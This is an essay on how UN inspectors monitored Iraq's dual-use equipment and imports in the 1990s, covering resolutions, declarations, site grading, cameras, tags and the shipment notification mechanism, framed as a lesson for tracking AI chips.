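# Monitoring Iraq's dual-use imports and facilities in the 1990s, and what it offers for tracking AI chips

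## What the Security Council required of Iraq, and who carried it out

From 1991 to 1998, international inspectors searched and monitored Iraqi factories, laboratories and missile workshops on behalf of the United Nations Security Council. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition had driven it out early the next year. As a condition of the ceasefire, the Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The inspectors had to find and destroy what existed, then check indefinitely that Iraq did not rebuild it. In 1996 the Council added a requirement that both Iraq and the supplier's government tell the inspectors when Iraq bought certain goods abroad.

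The designers of that reporting system were planning for the period after the trade embargo, when Iraq would be free to buy these goods. The embargo was still in force in 1996, and few of the goods were arriving. In the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *3644th Meeting* (1996), the German ambassador, Tono Eitel, said the aim was to prevent "the misuse of items legally imported into Iraq". The case therefore bears on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models, when a government has allowed their sale. The buyer holds the chips lawfully, as Iraq would have held its imported machinery, and the remaining task is to check where they are, who uses them and for what.

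### Why destroying the weapons was not enough

The Council gave the chemical, biological and missile work to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical warfare agent and 28,000 chemical munitions between 1992 and 1994. Iraq built the two plants that disposed of the agent, often using equipment from its chemical weapons programme.

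Such goods are dual-use items, meaning equipment, material or technology with both permitted civilian uses and banned weapons uses. (UNSCOM sometimes called them "dual-purpose".) One example is a fermenter, a closed tank in which microbes multiply under controlled conditions, which both vaccine factories and germ-weapons factories need. The nutrients that feed the microbes, called growth media, are also dual-use. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM pointed out that hospitals could use Iraq's imported growth media in diagnosis, and that a factory could use them to grow bacteria in bulk for vaccines or weapons.

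Machine tools raise the same difficulty. A flow-forming machine stretches a spinning piece of metal over a mould to make thin-walled tubes for gas cylinders or for sections of a missile's combustion chamber. UNSCOM gave the combustion chamber as an example in its closing report, which was circulated to the Council with the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Missiles were especially awkward because the Council let Iraq keep the shorter-range ones. No technical boundary separates a missile that flies 149 kilometres, the range Iraq declared for its Samoud, from one that flies further. So Iraq had a legitimate missile industry, with much of the equipment that a banned one would need.

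Inspecting a machine does not establish why its owner bought it. Iraq denied for years that it had acquired certain production equipment for banned missiles. UNSCOM began investigating in 1993, had enough evidence by early 1995, and finished destroying or disabling the equipment that July over strong Iraqi protests. In November 1995, Iraq admitted that UNSCOM had been right.

Destruction also leaves the know-how in place. Amorim (1999), reporting for a UN panel of experts in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, noted that simple and generally dual-use equipment is enough to make biological agents, and that Iraq knew how to make them quickly and in volume. Removing every fermenter and precision machine would also have removed much of Iraq's medicine and industry. The Council let Iraq keep most of this equipment and had inspectors monitor its use.

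### The resolutions up to October 1991

The Council built the system in stages under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose obligations on states without their consent.

The Security Council imposed the trade embargo in August 1990 with Resolution 661, which also set up the Sanctions Committee, made up of Council members, to administer it. The embargo exempted medicine, food and other essential civilian supplies. These exemptions mattered later because some humanitarian goods are also dual-use.

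Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set out the ceasefire terms. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its banned weapons and the sites connected with them, and it had to hand them over for destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" under international supervision. In paragraph 10, the Council also required Iraq to promise never to use, develop, build or acquire such weapons again, and gave the UN Secretary-General 120 days to submit a plan for monitoring its compliance. Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April. Twelve days later, according to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, it declared some chemical weapons and 53 missiles and said it had no biological weapons programme, though in July 1995 it admitted to an offensive one.

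By the summer of 1991, Iraqi personnel had fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment. The Council responded on 15 August with Resolution 707, demanding "full, final and complete" disclosure of the weapons programmes, access to records and an end to concealment. It also temporarily restricted Iraq's nuclear activities. Iraq needed approval even to move or convert some of the equipment for non-nuclear work, as the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995) explains.

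The UN Security Council established the long-term monitoring system in Resolution 715, on 11 October 1991. The resolution approved two monitoring plans, one for UNSCOM and one for the nuclear inspectors, and demanded that Iraq meet its obligations under them unconditionally. The import reporting originated in paragraph 7, where the Council asked for a mechanism to monitor "any future sales or supplies" of relevant items to Iraq, though it took more than four years to put one in place.

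### Three bodies

UNSCOM was a subsidiary organ of the Council and reported directly to it. It was responsible for the chemical, biological and missile programs. It received no money from the regular UN budget and was funded mostly by frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions. Governments lent it most of its staff.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not use civil nuclear material in weapons, was responsible for nuclear matters. However, UNSCOM supplied the IAEA with aircraft and logistics, and only UNSCOM could designate additional sites for inspection, including nuclear sites.

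The Sanctions Committee decided which goods could enter Iraq as exceptions to the embargo, but it carried out no inspections. UNSCOM and the IAEA had to establish what happened to dual-use items once they were in Iraq, so even a purchase that the embargo allowed could need monitoring.

### Iraq's objection

Before the vote on Resolution 715, Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir al-Anbari, attacked the plans at length. According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991), he said they would put Iraq under "permanent trusteeship" and keep the sanctions in force indefinitely. He argued that Resolution 687 was about weapons, but UNSCOM's plan reached into civilian industry, science and medicine and covered anything Iraq might one day misuse. He asked how anyone could determine that Iraq would put a given material to a prohibited purpose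 in the future.

Al-Anbari objected that although only the Council could change UNSCOM's plan, UNSCOM could revise the annexes, which contained much of the substance, after merely informing the Council. He said Iraq would need UNSCOM's permission for some research on diseases. Its purchases of dual-use goods would go to the Sanctions Committee, where any member could veto them, and he argued that this would make a provisional embargo permanent. He also warned countries supporting the plan that they might be its next targets.

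The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, replied that Iraq was still hiding parts of its weapons programmes and had misused its peaceful nuclear facilities. Britain's David Hannay addressed the complaint about civilian goods. He said Iraq had called its nuclear weapons programme "Petrochemicals Project Number 3" and had imported parts for a giant gun as "pipes for petrochemical plant", so it had only itself to blame for any problem over dual use. Days earlier, Iraqi forces had held inspectors in a car park for four days in a dispute over nuclear documents. All fifteen members voted for the resolution.

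Hannay explained why Iraq had earned suspicion but did not answer al-Anbari's question, which probably no one could have answered. The purpose of a dual-use item depends on its owner and can change, so monitoring that begins only after proof of a banned purpose will usually come too late. Al-Anbari was right that monitoring without such proof makes the system very broad. His complaint about vague lists also had some merit. UNSCOM later found that the annexes needed more detail, Iraq asked for the same, and UNSCOM issued revised annexes in March 1995.

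### Two years of refusal

In October 1991, soon after the vote on Resolution 715, Iraq called the monitoring plans unlawful and said it was not ready to comply. Its refusal did not change its obligations under Chapter VII, but it delayed monitoring for two years because inspectors needed Iraqi declarations and access to set up a permanent system. When UNSCOM tried interim monitoring of missile sites in 1993, Iraq at first refused to let it install cameras at two engine test stands.

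Iraq accepted Resolution 715 on 26 November 1993, after talks with UNSCOM and the IAEA that autumn. The IAEA stationed resident inspectors in Baghdad at the end of August 1994 and considered its plan operational from then. UNSCOM's resident missile team started work the same month. By April 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring in all its areas, and it reported that Iraq had cooperated fully in setting up the system. In the same report, it warned that Iraq had not accounted for materials bought for its past biological programme, and that until Iraq did so, UNSCOM could not be confident it was monitoring everything it should.

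### The sponsors' case for import reporting

UNSCOM sent the Sanctions Committee a proposal for the import mechanism in May 1994. To avoid confusion, UNSCOM wanted to keep the mechanism entirely separate from the embargo. The Committee would make the final decision on an item while the embargo covered it. Once the embargo on that item ended, or the Committee granted an exemption, the sale would fall under the reporting system. The Committee's members first wanted a more precise list of goods, and the proposal did not reach the Council until December 1995.

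The Council approved the import-monitoring mechanism on 27 March 1996 as Resolution 1051, again unanimously and under Chapter VII. This time the duties fell on every state that might supply Iraq as well as on Iraq. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996) describes the mechanism as a way to provide information in good time and expressly not as international licensing. The Sanctions Committee would go on deciding individual sales until the Council ruled otherwise. This at least partly addressed al-Anbari's fear of a permanent veto on Iraqi trade, since on paper the veto would end with the embargo.

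France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States sponsored the resolution and presented it partly as a benefit to Iraq. Eitel called the mechanism a prerequisite for lifting sanctions. Francesco Paolo Fulci of Italy argued that it would encourage other countries and their companies to trade with Iraq again. Karl Inderfurth of the United States was more guarded. He said the mechanism would immediately help with the small volume of current imports, and would be essential if the Council was ever to believe in Iraq's good intentions, which Washington still very much doubted.

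Egypt and Russia voted in favour with reservations. Egypt's delegate pointed out that the mechanism had no time limit, which he called unprecedented for the Council. Al-Anbari's 1991 objection on this point still stood. Russia wanted guarantees for trade secrets. It also worried that UNSCOM might object to one country's deliveries as exceeding Iraq's legitimate needs while allowing another's, which suggested that reporting might be harder to separate from licensing than the text implied.

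The members also disagreed about timing. Russia held that the mechanism could work in practice only after sanctions ended, when Iraq would begin to import dual-use items. Germany and Britain wanted it sooner because such items were already entering Iraq as humanitarian exceptions. Britain also expected more of them if Iraq agreed to sell oil to pay for civilian goods, as the Council had authorised in 1995. The Council chose the earlier start. Iraq had to begin reporting by 26 May 1996, and other governments had to begin on 1 October, after only one had told UNSCOM that it was not ready.

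Full reporting lasted little more than two years. Iraq's cooperation broke down in stages during 1997 and 1998, and the inspectors left on 16 December 1998. US and British forces began air strikes that day, the American president told Congress. A year later, the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, through Resolution 1284. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to the vote list in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). The embargo continued after UNSCOM was replaced. In December 2002 the Council was still renewing the oil-for-food programme, and the open trade that Eitel and his colleagues had designed the reporting for had not begun.

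## Listing the equipment and watching the sites

When Iraq accepted Resolution 715 in November 1993, UNSCOM had spent two and a half years on Iraq's weapons plants but had never visited much of the civilian industry that the monitoring plans also covered. Before inspectors could tell whether anyone had moved or misused a dual-use item, they had to work out which items mattered, where Iraq kept them and how closely to watch each site. They did most of that work in 1994. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1994), UNSCOM carried out 44 inspections in the thirty months before Iraq's acceptance. It carried out or began another 29 in the next ten months, 24 of them to set up the monitoring system.

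Import reporting, once it began, depended on this earlier work. If a supplier reported shipping a fermenter, inspectors still had to find it, mark it and account for it until it stopped working or Iraq disposed of it.

### The lists of items

The annexes to the 1991 monitoring plans listed the items to be monitored. UNSCOM had separate annexes for chemical, biological and missile items, and the IAEA had one for nuclear items. The biological annex included production equipment, stocks of microorganisms, equipment for breeding disease carriers, and munitions that could spread an agent. The chemical lists were broader than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention because UNSCOM drew on what it knew of Iraq's production methods.

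Both Iraq and the exporting governments found the original wording too vague and wanted technical definitions that would settle whether a given machine was covered. UNSCOM redrafted its annexes during 1994, and in June a team went through the draft missile definitions with Iraqi experts in Baghdad. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes the later steps. In October, an informal seminar of international experts accepted most of UNSCOM's draft and proposed further changes. A seminar in January 1995 reviewed the near-final lists and the forms that exporting governments would fill in. UNSCOM sent its revised annexes to the Security Council on 17 March 1995, and the IAEA's followed six days later.

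For missiles, UNSCOM took most of its changes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier governments that sets common controls on missile-related exports. Officials in those countries already worked with its definitions, which presumably made the new annex easier to apply. Other entries in the annexes did not match any existing agreement, and some governments had trouble working out what they covered. This problem outlasted the revision, according to the closing report that Türk and van Walsum circulated in January 1999. The chemical annex covered mixtures as well as pure chemicals so, read strictly, it included soap, paint, medicines and cosmetics. UNSCOM wanted to tell Iraq and its suppliers that it did not need reports on those products.

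Inside Iraq, UNSCOM wanted to concentrate on technologies that Iraq had already mastered, since Iraq could use those to make weapons again without outside help. At the border, it looked for whatever Iraq would have to buy abroad to restart a programme. For example, Iraqi engineering plants could build some of the vessels that a chemical weapons factory needs, but they depended on imported corrosion-resistant alloys, so UNSCOM had to inspect the workshops and get reports of alloy imports. To decide what to monitor in each place, UNSCOM had to know what Iraq had achieved in its old programmes, which is one reason it kept investigating them while it set up the monitoring.

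UNSCOM monitored more than the equipment listed in the annexes. At the most important missile plants, Iraq had to declare all equipment, listed or not, and any movement of it. UNSCOM also tagged some unlisted machines because Iraq had bought or used them for banned missiles. It accepted that there were probably similar untagged machines elsewhere in the country, but it wanted to know if machinery began moving from a declared plant to an undeclared site.

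### Iraq's declarations

Iraq had to declare its dual-use items and activities every six months. When it accepted Resolution 715, Iraq asked UNSCOM to treat papers it had already submitted as its first declarations. UNSCOM found the papers inadequate and drew up standard forms.

The biological forms show how slowly this went. UNSCOM handed them over in December 1993. In January, Iraq returned forms for 35 sites with some questions only partly answered. UNSCOM revised the forms in March to cover the gaps, but inspectors who visited the sites in April and May found that the answers still did not match what they saw. After talks in Baghdad in June, UNSCOM asked for more information on 24 sites. At the end of September, it sent another team with a list of what was missing. UNSCOM attributed part of the trouble to inexperience, since many of the Iraqi officials filling in the forms had never dealt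 with inspectors. It also acknowledged that it needed to explain the requirements better.

Once the system was running, Iraq submitted its biological declarations each January and July, and inspectors spent the following weeks checking them on site. A half-yearly missile declaration ran to about 1,000 pages, and the biological declarations were the bulkiest of any field. In the missile declarations, Iraq had to list every surface-to-surface missile with a range above 50 kilometres and any missile it could convert into one. This threshold was well below the legal limit of 150 kilometres so that inspectors would know about permitted missiles whose range Iraq might try to extend.

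UNSCOM required monthly reports for some key biological sites, in addition to the six-monthly ones, because a vaccine plant's activity can change a lot in six months. It chose a set of measurements for each site, such as staff numbers, water and electricity use, animals used, materials received and products made. Although none of these would reveal a weapon directly, they showed inspectors how a site normally operated, so inspectors could ask about changes such as a jump in electricity use with no increase in vaccine production.

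UNSCOM considered Iraq's missile declarations generally complete and correct, although Iraq sometimes withheld information, citing national security. The chemical declarations improved over four years but still had gaps, and inspectors repeatedly found biological equipment that Iraq had left out. UNSCOM often discovered that a factory had given accurate data to the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors, and that the directorate had then altered it (United Nations, 1997). Inspectors could catch this by comparing a declaration with the original that the site had kept.

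Even a false declaration could help inspectors. Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, describes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* how inspectors started from Iraq's declarations and tested them for internal consistency and against outside evidence. Iraq said early on that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme, and that they had done defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that the declared staff included leaders and technicians but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. It eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

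### Baseline inspections

Iraq declared to UNSCOM what was at a site, and a baseline inspection established what was actually there, whether the site needed monitoring and, if so, what kind. The inspectors followed the production process through the plant, recorded the equipment and judged what someone could make with it. They then wrote a protocol for the site, a standing file with maps, diagrams, earlier findings and instructions for later inspectors. It set out how often to visit, what to check, which items to tag and whether a camera would help.

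UNSCOM started with missile sites because it knew them best. One team visited more than 30 of them between 30 March and 20 May 1994 and wrote a protocol for each. Chemical teams went to 14 sites of particular concern, then to 22 in the oil and petrochemical industry and 12 connected mainly with fertiliser. By the end of the year UNSCOM had covered 57 chemical sites, and early in 1995 it added 17 universities, colleges and research institutes and five military depots. According to the United Nations report of April 1995, only two facilities, both connected with mixing pesticides, could have produced banned chemicals as they stood. Chemical monitoring therefore mostly meant watching for anyone rebuilding a plant.

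The biological baselines took the longest to complete. In the summer of 1994, one team set out to write protocols for 55 sites. It made three ten-day trips to Iraq, each followed by six days of drafting in Bahrain, and kept finding that the sites did not match the declarations. Iraq had also moved some equipment between inspections without reporting it, so one team's inventory contradicted the next team's. In December 1994, UNSCOM instead placed a temporary monitoring team in Baghdad and audited the ten priority sites where the records disagreed most, examining import and maintenance records as well as the equipment. By March 1995, the temporary teams had made 51 visits to 20 sites. This approach worked well enough for regular monitoring to begin in April, but it took so many people that UNSCOM could use it at only a few sites.

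A baseline also goes out of date. UNSCOM learned over four years that Iraq tended to understate its technical skill, and Iraq's permitted missile work was advancing. Inspectors therefore carried out new baseline inspections of missile production equipment at the end of 1997 and of the solid-fuel missile industry in mid-1998. UNSCOM said more of these inspections were needed to update the system.

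### Grading the sites

UNSCOM did not have the staff to treat every site alike. By January 1999 its missile list had about 80 entries, and Türk and van Walsum give the grades:

- Twelve key facilities developed, tested or produced Iraq's permitted missiles. They had frequent unannounced inspections, cameras at several points and tags on important equipment, and Iraq had to report every movement of equipment.
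- Eighteen supporting facilities designed or made parts and tools for those missiles. Inspectors came less often and checked the number and type of parts.
- Twenty dual-use facilities had listed equipment that, according to Iraq, did no missile work. They had occasional visits, and cameras on particular machines.
- Eight sites from the old banned programmes were mostly abandoned, and aircraft generally checked that they stayed so.
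- About ten military sites maintained or operated permitted missiles. UNSCOM limited its visits there after the first round, out of regard for Iraq's security concerns.

The remaining entries were places such as former hiding sites and the pits where Iraq had destroyed missiles.

The grades were based on risk, but they also depended partly on what Iraq declared. A supporting facility and a dual-use facility could own the same kind of machine, and the difference was whether Iraq had declared that the machine served its missile programme. UNSCOM used cameras to cover part of the risk of relying on these declarations, and it expected some dual-use facilities to need more attention as Iraq acquired more equipment.

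The chemical list had 166 sites. Iraq had declared about 120 of them, and UNSCOM added the other 46 on its own initiative, including research laboratories, military sites and about ten organisations that bought or distributed listed goods. A monitoring system built around factories can easily overlook these buyers and distributors because they may own no production equipment, but their files and warehouses can show where imported goods went.

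Biological monitoring had the widest reach. UNSCOM was monitoring about 80 biological sites in April 1995 and 86 two years later. By 1999 its list had grown to more than 250 sites, 91 of which had to make declarations every six months. Inspectors ranked the sites by their equipment, how easy they would be to convert, their current activities and whether they had taken part in the old weapons programme. The list included dairies, hospitals and breweries, because brewing also uses fermentation equipment.

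In April 1997 UNSCOM reported that it was regularly monitoring more than 300 sites across its three fields. The three lists from 1999 have nearly 500 entries in total, but they overlap. About 40 of the chemical sites also appear on another list, often because a large complex made both explosives and other goods. UNSCOM kept the right to inspect anywhere in Iraq, including at unlisted sites.

### Check points

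UNSCOM decided to run the least intrusive monitoring system that would still work. Even at a key missile plant, it concentrated on "check points", stages of development or production that certain essential missile parts had to pass through. It identified about 50 and kept most of them under continuous camera surveillance.

For liquid-fuelled missiles, one check point was the flow-forming machine that shaped sections of the combustion chamber. For solid-fuelled missiles, it was the chamber in which workers cast the motor. If inspectors knew how many combustion chambers a plant had made, they knew the maximum number of missiles Iraq could assemble from them, without having to count every other part. If Iraq declared fewer missiles than the chambers allowed, inspectors could ask to see the spare chambers. UNSCOM used the check points both to estimate production and to detect parts diverted to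 undeclared uses.

The method works only if the parts must pass through the monitored machines. Iraq could avoid the camera by using a second flow-forming machine in an unlisted workshop. UNSCOM accepted this and described its aim as denying Iraq the use of its declared plants for banned work. Anyone who wanted to build a long-range missile would then have to do so elsewhere, so UNSCOM also inspected unlisted sites.

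Biological weapons production had no comparable bottleneck. Iraq declared that it had made 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, in small glass jars. UNSCOM still watched the equipment needed for large-scale production, including fermenters, dryers to turn the wet product into powder, mills to grind it finely enough to inhale, and container-filling machines. This made a big programme harder to hide, but it would have done little against someone working slowly with many small jars. The lack of a bottleneck helps to explain why the biological list was three times as long as the missile list.

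### Cameras, tags and air samplers

UNSCOM divided its monitoring equipment among the fields according to what it could learn by using it in each. The figures below come from Türk and van Walsum and date from January 1999, except for the number of cameras at biological sites, which the United Nations counted in April 1995.

| | Missile | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sites | about 80 | 166 | over 250 |
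| Tagged dual-use items | 38 | 833, at 20 sites | 1,334 |
| Cameras | 74, at 15 sites | 30, at 7 sites | 24, at 5 sites |
| Automatic air samplers | none reported | 23, at 15 sites | none reported |
| Resident team | 5 to 7 technical inspectors | 12 to 14 | 8 to 10 |

Cameras were best suited to monitoring missile work. A typical installation had one or more cameras, sometimes with a sensor to trigger them, and a recorder and radio transmitter at the site. Staff at the Baghdad centre could view the picture with a short delay, and they reviewed the time-lapse tapes later. By watching a flow-forming machine, they could estimate the number and quality of the parts the plant made. At an engine test stand, they could see every test, including any that Iraq had not announced.

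In chemical plants, the cameras mainly showed whether anyone had rearranged or altered the equipment. At biological sites, UNSCOM called them a secondary tool. Footage shows when a fermenter is running, but the vessel looks much the same whether it holds a vaccine strain or anthrax. UNSCOM planned to add temperature and movement sensors to record how often and how long a vessel ran, so that inspectors could compare the production time with the declared output.

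The camera network was also hard to maintain. Radio links deteriorated in Iraqi conditions, and some sites had no usable link to Baghdad. By 1999, manufacturers may have stopped supplying or repairing parts at a reasonable price. Six people in Iraq kept the network running. UNSCOM estimated that an upgrade would cost $4 million to $5 million and that running the system would cost about $900,000 a year.

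Tags were cheaper and did a simpler job, which was to let inspectors quickly confirm on a later visit that the same machine was still in place. The tags for biological equipment had bar codes and showed whether someone had tried to remove them. When inspectors attached one, they photographed the item and recorded its location, origin and past use, and UNSCOM entered the details in a database. In the first biological tagging mission, in May and June 1994, a team recorded 330 pieces of equipment at about 31 sites in eleven days. By that autumn some tags were damaged or missing, and UNSCOM sent another team to find out why.

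Tags identified equipment but did not stop Iraq from moving it, so UNSCOM added rules about movement. Under a procedure drawn up by the 1994 biological team, Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before it moved or modified an inventoried item, and could go ahead if UNSCOM did not object. The chemical rule was stricter. Iraq had to give the same notice of any move of tagged equipment or listed chemicals, state their future use, and wait for UNSCOM's approval. Staff in New York assessed each proposal, and the resident inspectors then checked that Iraq had done what it proposed. UNSCOM accepted most requests but rejected a few that would have created a plant Iraq could use for weapons without modifying it. In several cases Iraq moved equipment without permission. When UNSCOM found out, it stopped the activity and investigated.

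An inspector can use tags to identify which reactor vessel is missing, but only after arriving at the site, and the tags don't show where the vessel went. They also don't show what is inside a vessel that is still in place.

In June 1994 an UNSCOM team also tagged more than 1,300 of Iraq's permitted missiles, so that nobody could extend their range without disturbing a tag. Checking all of them repeatedly would have taken much of Iraq's missile force out of service, and Iraq had raised security objections, so the two sides agreed on sampling. Up to three times a year, UNSCOM picked up to 10 per cent of the tagged missiles and gave Iraq the list ten days ahead. Iraq then presented the missiles at places it chose. The advance notice would not help Iraq hide a broken tag if the tags were as tamper-proof as intended. But sampling slowed detection, since three samples covered less than a third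 of the missiles each year. UNSCOM estimated that it might need up to three years to find a small number of modified missiles.

The sampling also covered only the missiles that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM had tagged. UNSCOM at first left out the SA-2, or Volga, an anti-aircraft missile, to accommodate Iraq's concerns. After August 1995, Iraq revealed that it had secretly been converting some SA-2s to hit ground targets, and UNSCOM tagged the SA-2s in 1996. UNSCOM's checks never found a banned modification on a tagged missile.

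Unlike cameras and tags, air samplers collected evidence of the chemicals themselves. Each one automatically drew in air at a chemical site and stored the samples in a magazine. Inspectors changed the magazines every four weeks, so a sample could be a month old before anyone analysed it. The laboratory at the Baghdad centre did the analysis and could detect some substances at a few parts per billion. UNSCOM always placed a camera beside a sampler, because the sampler could not show that someone had covered its intake. In its last two years, UNSCOM also tried an infrared instrument that measured a plant's emissions from a distance. It hoped to learn each plant's normal pattern and later notice changes without going inside.

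UNSCOM also monitored sites from the air. The United States lent it a U-2, a high-altitude surveillance plane, and UNSCOM told the American government which places it wanted photographed. The photographs showed new buildings and helped inspectors plan visits, including to sites that Iraq had never declared. Helicopters gave a closer view, but their flights rarely surprised Iraq, which insisted on about twelve hours' notice of the area they would fly in.

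### Routine inspections

UNSCOM regarded all this equipment as support for its inspectors. The resident missile team made about 350 inspections a year, most of them without notice, compared with the roughly 150 that UNSCOM had planned in 1994. On a normal visit, they watched the work in progress, compared it with Iraq's declarations, checked for the tagged items and questioned the staff. They did not regularly search files or computers, hold formal interviews or take samples. UNSCOM later thought it might have to, because a design office can do a great deal of missile work that inspectors would not see on the factory floor.

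Inspectors drove from Baghdad with an Iraqi escort, so even when they came "without notice", the authorities in the more distant regions effectively had several hours' warning. Reaching a chemical site took two to three hours in central Iraq and five to six in the north or south. UNSCOM considered opening bases in Mosul and Basra, from which it could have reached practically every listed site within two hours, but it never did. A complete round of the chemical sites took about two months.

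UNSCOM flew in specialists for work beyond the resident inspectors' skills. Twice a year, a team reviewed Iraq's missile research to check whether the monitoring still suited the technology. When Iraq began flight-testing the Samoud in 1997, UNSCOM sent test engineers with precision scales and instruments for measuring the volume of the fuel tanks. They compared the missile's actual weights and volumes with those Iraq had declared, because the declared range meant little unless the missile matched its declared design.

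Tucker recounts a case that shows the value of expert inspectors. The Al Hakam factory, south-west of Baghdad, supposedly made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Its pesticide line had a spray dryer that could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to stay in the air and enter people's lungs. Inspectors who understood pesticides saw that the dryer did not fit the declared product, a mismatch that an equipment list alone would not have revealed. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had built the plant for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996.

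### The IAEA's methods

The IAEA's resident inspectors worked from the same Baghdad centre, starting with a team of two. The IAEA reported that between October 1994 and April 1995 they made more than 160 inspections at about 70 facilities, 23 of which they had never inspected. Much of their work overlapped with the missile team's, because the precision machines that make missile parts can also make parts for uranium enrichment. The two organisations shared some cameras. When Iraq asked to move a machine tool with possible nuclear uses, the IAEA assessed its nuclear significance, and UNSCOM then considered its value for all kinds of weapons before deciding.

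The IAEA could also look for nuclear work at sites that nobody had listed. Nuclear facilities can release traces of radioactive material into nearby water. In November 1992, the IAEA took samples at more than 50 points along Iraq's main waterways to establish the natural background, and repeated the survey every six months to look for changes. UNSCOM's helicopters carried the sampling teams as far as Zakho, near the Turkish border, and Basra in the south. UNSCOM also agreed to fit air samplers to the helicopters. Missile workshops release no such distinctive trace, so UNSCOM had no equivalent way to find undeclared ones.

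The IAEA sometimes had to check tips as well as sites. In 1995 it investigated five documents from an anonymous sender, who claimed they proved that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA compared their language and layout with Iraqi documents seized in 1991, interviewed the people supposedly involved and took environmental samples. It found wrong job titles, unlikely technical details and terms that Iraqi officials did not use. In July it concluded that the documents were not authentic and that there was no credible evidence that the activities they described had taken place.

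### The inspectors

UNSCOM had more than 200 long-term staff across Baghdad, Bahrain and New York, and about 700 visiting specialists came on short missions each year. The governments that lent UNSCOM its experts paid their salaries, and UNSCOM paid for their travel and daily expenses. Governments also gave it cameras, laboratory equipment and surveillance flights, so its own budget was only about $35 million a year.

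The arrangement brought in skills the UN lacked, but the experts left quickly. UNSCOM had originally hoped to rotate them every three or six months and have them return for several tours. In practice, a chemical inspector normally stayed three months and needed about two of them to learn Iraq's chemical industry on the job, which left roughly one month of full effectiveness. A round of the chemical sites took two months, so an inspector might see many of them only once and have little chance to notice changes. UNSCOM could not easily fix this with more training, because a course of several weeks would have used up much of the tour.

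Visiting teams received some preparation in Bahrain, but Tucker considered inspectors who had served on several missions particularly valuable, because the evidence at a dual-use plant often lay in small details that only someone who knew the production process and the history of Iraq's programmes would recognise. One specialist usually couldn't judge such a plant alone, so team members had to pool what they saw. Tucker thought that most teams worked well together, although many inspectors' national interests influenced their thinking, perhaps unconsciously.

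Missile experts were the hardest to find. Few countries have the technology, and the people who understand it are well paid and busy at home. UNSCOM asked about 30 governments for resident missile inspectors, and 16 sent them. By 1999 it could rely on only a few. It warned that the training and expertise of its missile team had declined enough to threaten the monitoring.

To remedy this, UNSCOM wanted to keep a core of its own people. For the chemical team, it wanted inspectors on loan to stay at least six months, and five or six others to have contracts of two to three years so that they could take a proper course and remember what a plant had looked like the year before. It estimated that the whole monitoring system would then need more than 350 staff, most on UN contracts, and over $50 million a year for salaries and administration, well above UNSCOM's entire existing budget.

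## Reporting a shipment and following it to its user

The site records that UNSCOM and the IAEA compiled in 1994 and 1995 covered equipment already in Iraq. Once Iraq could import freely, every delivery of listed goods would make those records out of date, and inspectors could not count on spotting a new machine during a routine visit to one of several hundred sites. They needed to know in advance what was coming and where it was going.

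*Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (Eitel, 1995) gave the Security Council a set of rules for reporting and tracking shipments to Iraq, which the Sanctions Committee, UNSCOM and the IAEA had drafted together. The Council approved them in Resolution 1051 as the export/import mechanism. Iraq and the supplier's government each had to send a notification of any shipment of listed goods before it left. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York received and compared the two notifications, and inspectors in Iraq then checked the goods. An accompanying letter from Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's executive chairman, explained how the inspectors would apply the rules inside Iraq.

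### One machine, from order to factory floor

Suppose the embargo has ended, and a factory near Mosul that makes gas cylinders orders a flow-forming machine from a European toolmaker. Both companies are invented, but the steps follow the 1995 rules.

Iraq reports first, as early in the deal as it can. On its form, it names the toolmaker, describes the machine, lists the factory as the user and estimates the shipping date. Officials can identify the machine by a code from the United Nations' *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*. The code combines a letter for the nuclear, chemical, biological or missile annex with the paragraph and category where the item appears.

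Iraq delivers the form to the export/import office at the Baghdad centre, and staff there forward it to the joint unit. The drafters put the unit in New York because more governments had representatives there than anywhere else. They also wanted each government to have a single point of contact, so that one whose exporter was selling a machine with both missile and nuclear uses would not have to deal separately with UNSCOM in New York and the IAEA in Vienna.

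The joint unit gives the purchase a unique designator number for use in all later correspondence. At this stage the inspectors know what Iraq says it is buying, but the toolmaker's government may not have heard of the sale.

Iraq passes the number on to the toolmaker and must make sure that the company understands its part. The toolmaker informs its government, which fills in a different form and sends it to the joint unit under the same number. Without the number, staff in New York might not realise that the "cylinder-forming lathe" on Iraq's form and the model name on the other form refer to the same machine. The supplier's government knows only what its exporter has told it. It and Iraq do not see each other's forms, so only the joint unit can compare them.

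If the forms agree, the joint unit passes the case to UNSCOM, the IAEA or both. Both would probably want to know about this machine because of its possible nuclear uses. If the plan changes, for example if Iraq decides to send the machine to a different factory, Iraq and the supplier's government must each tell the joint unit as soon as they learn of the change.

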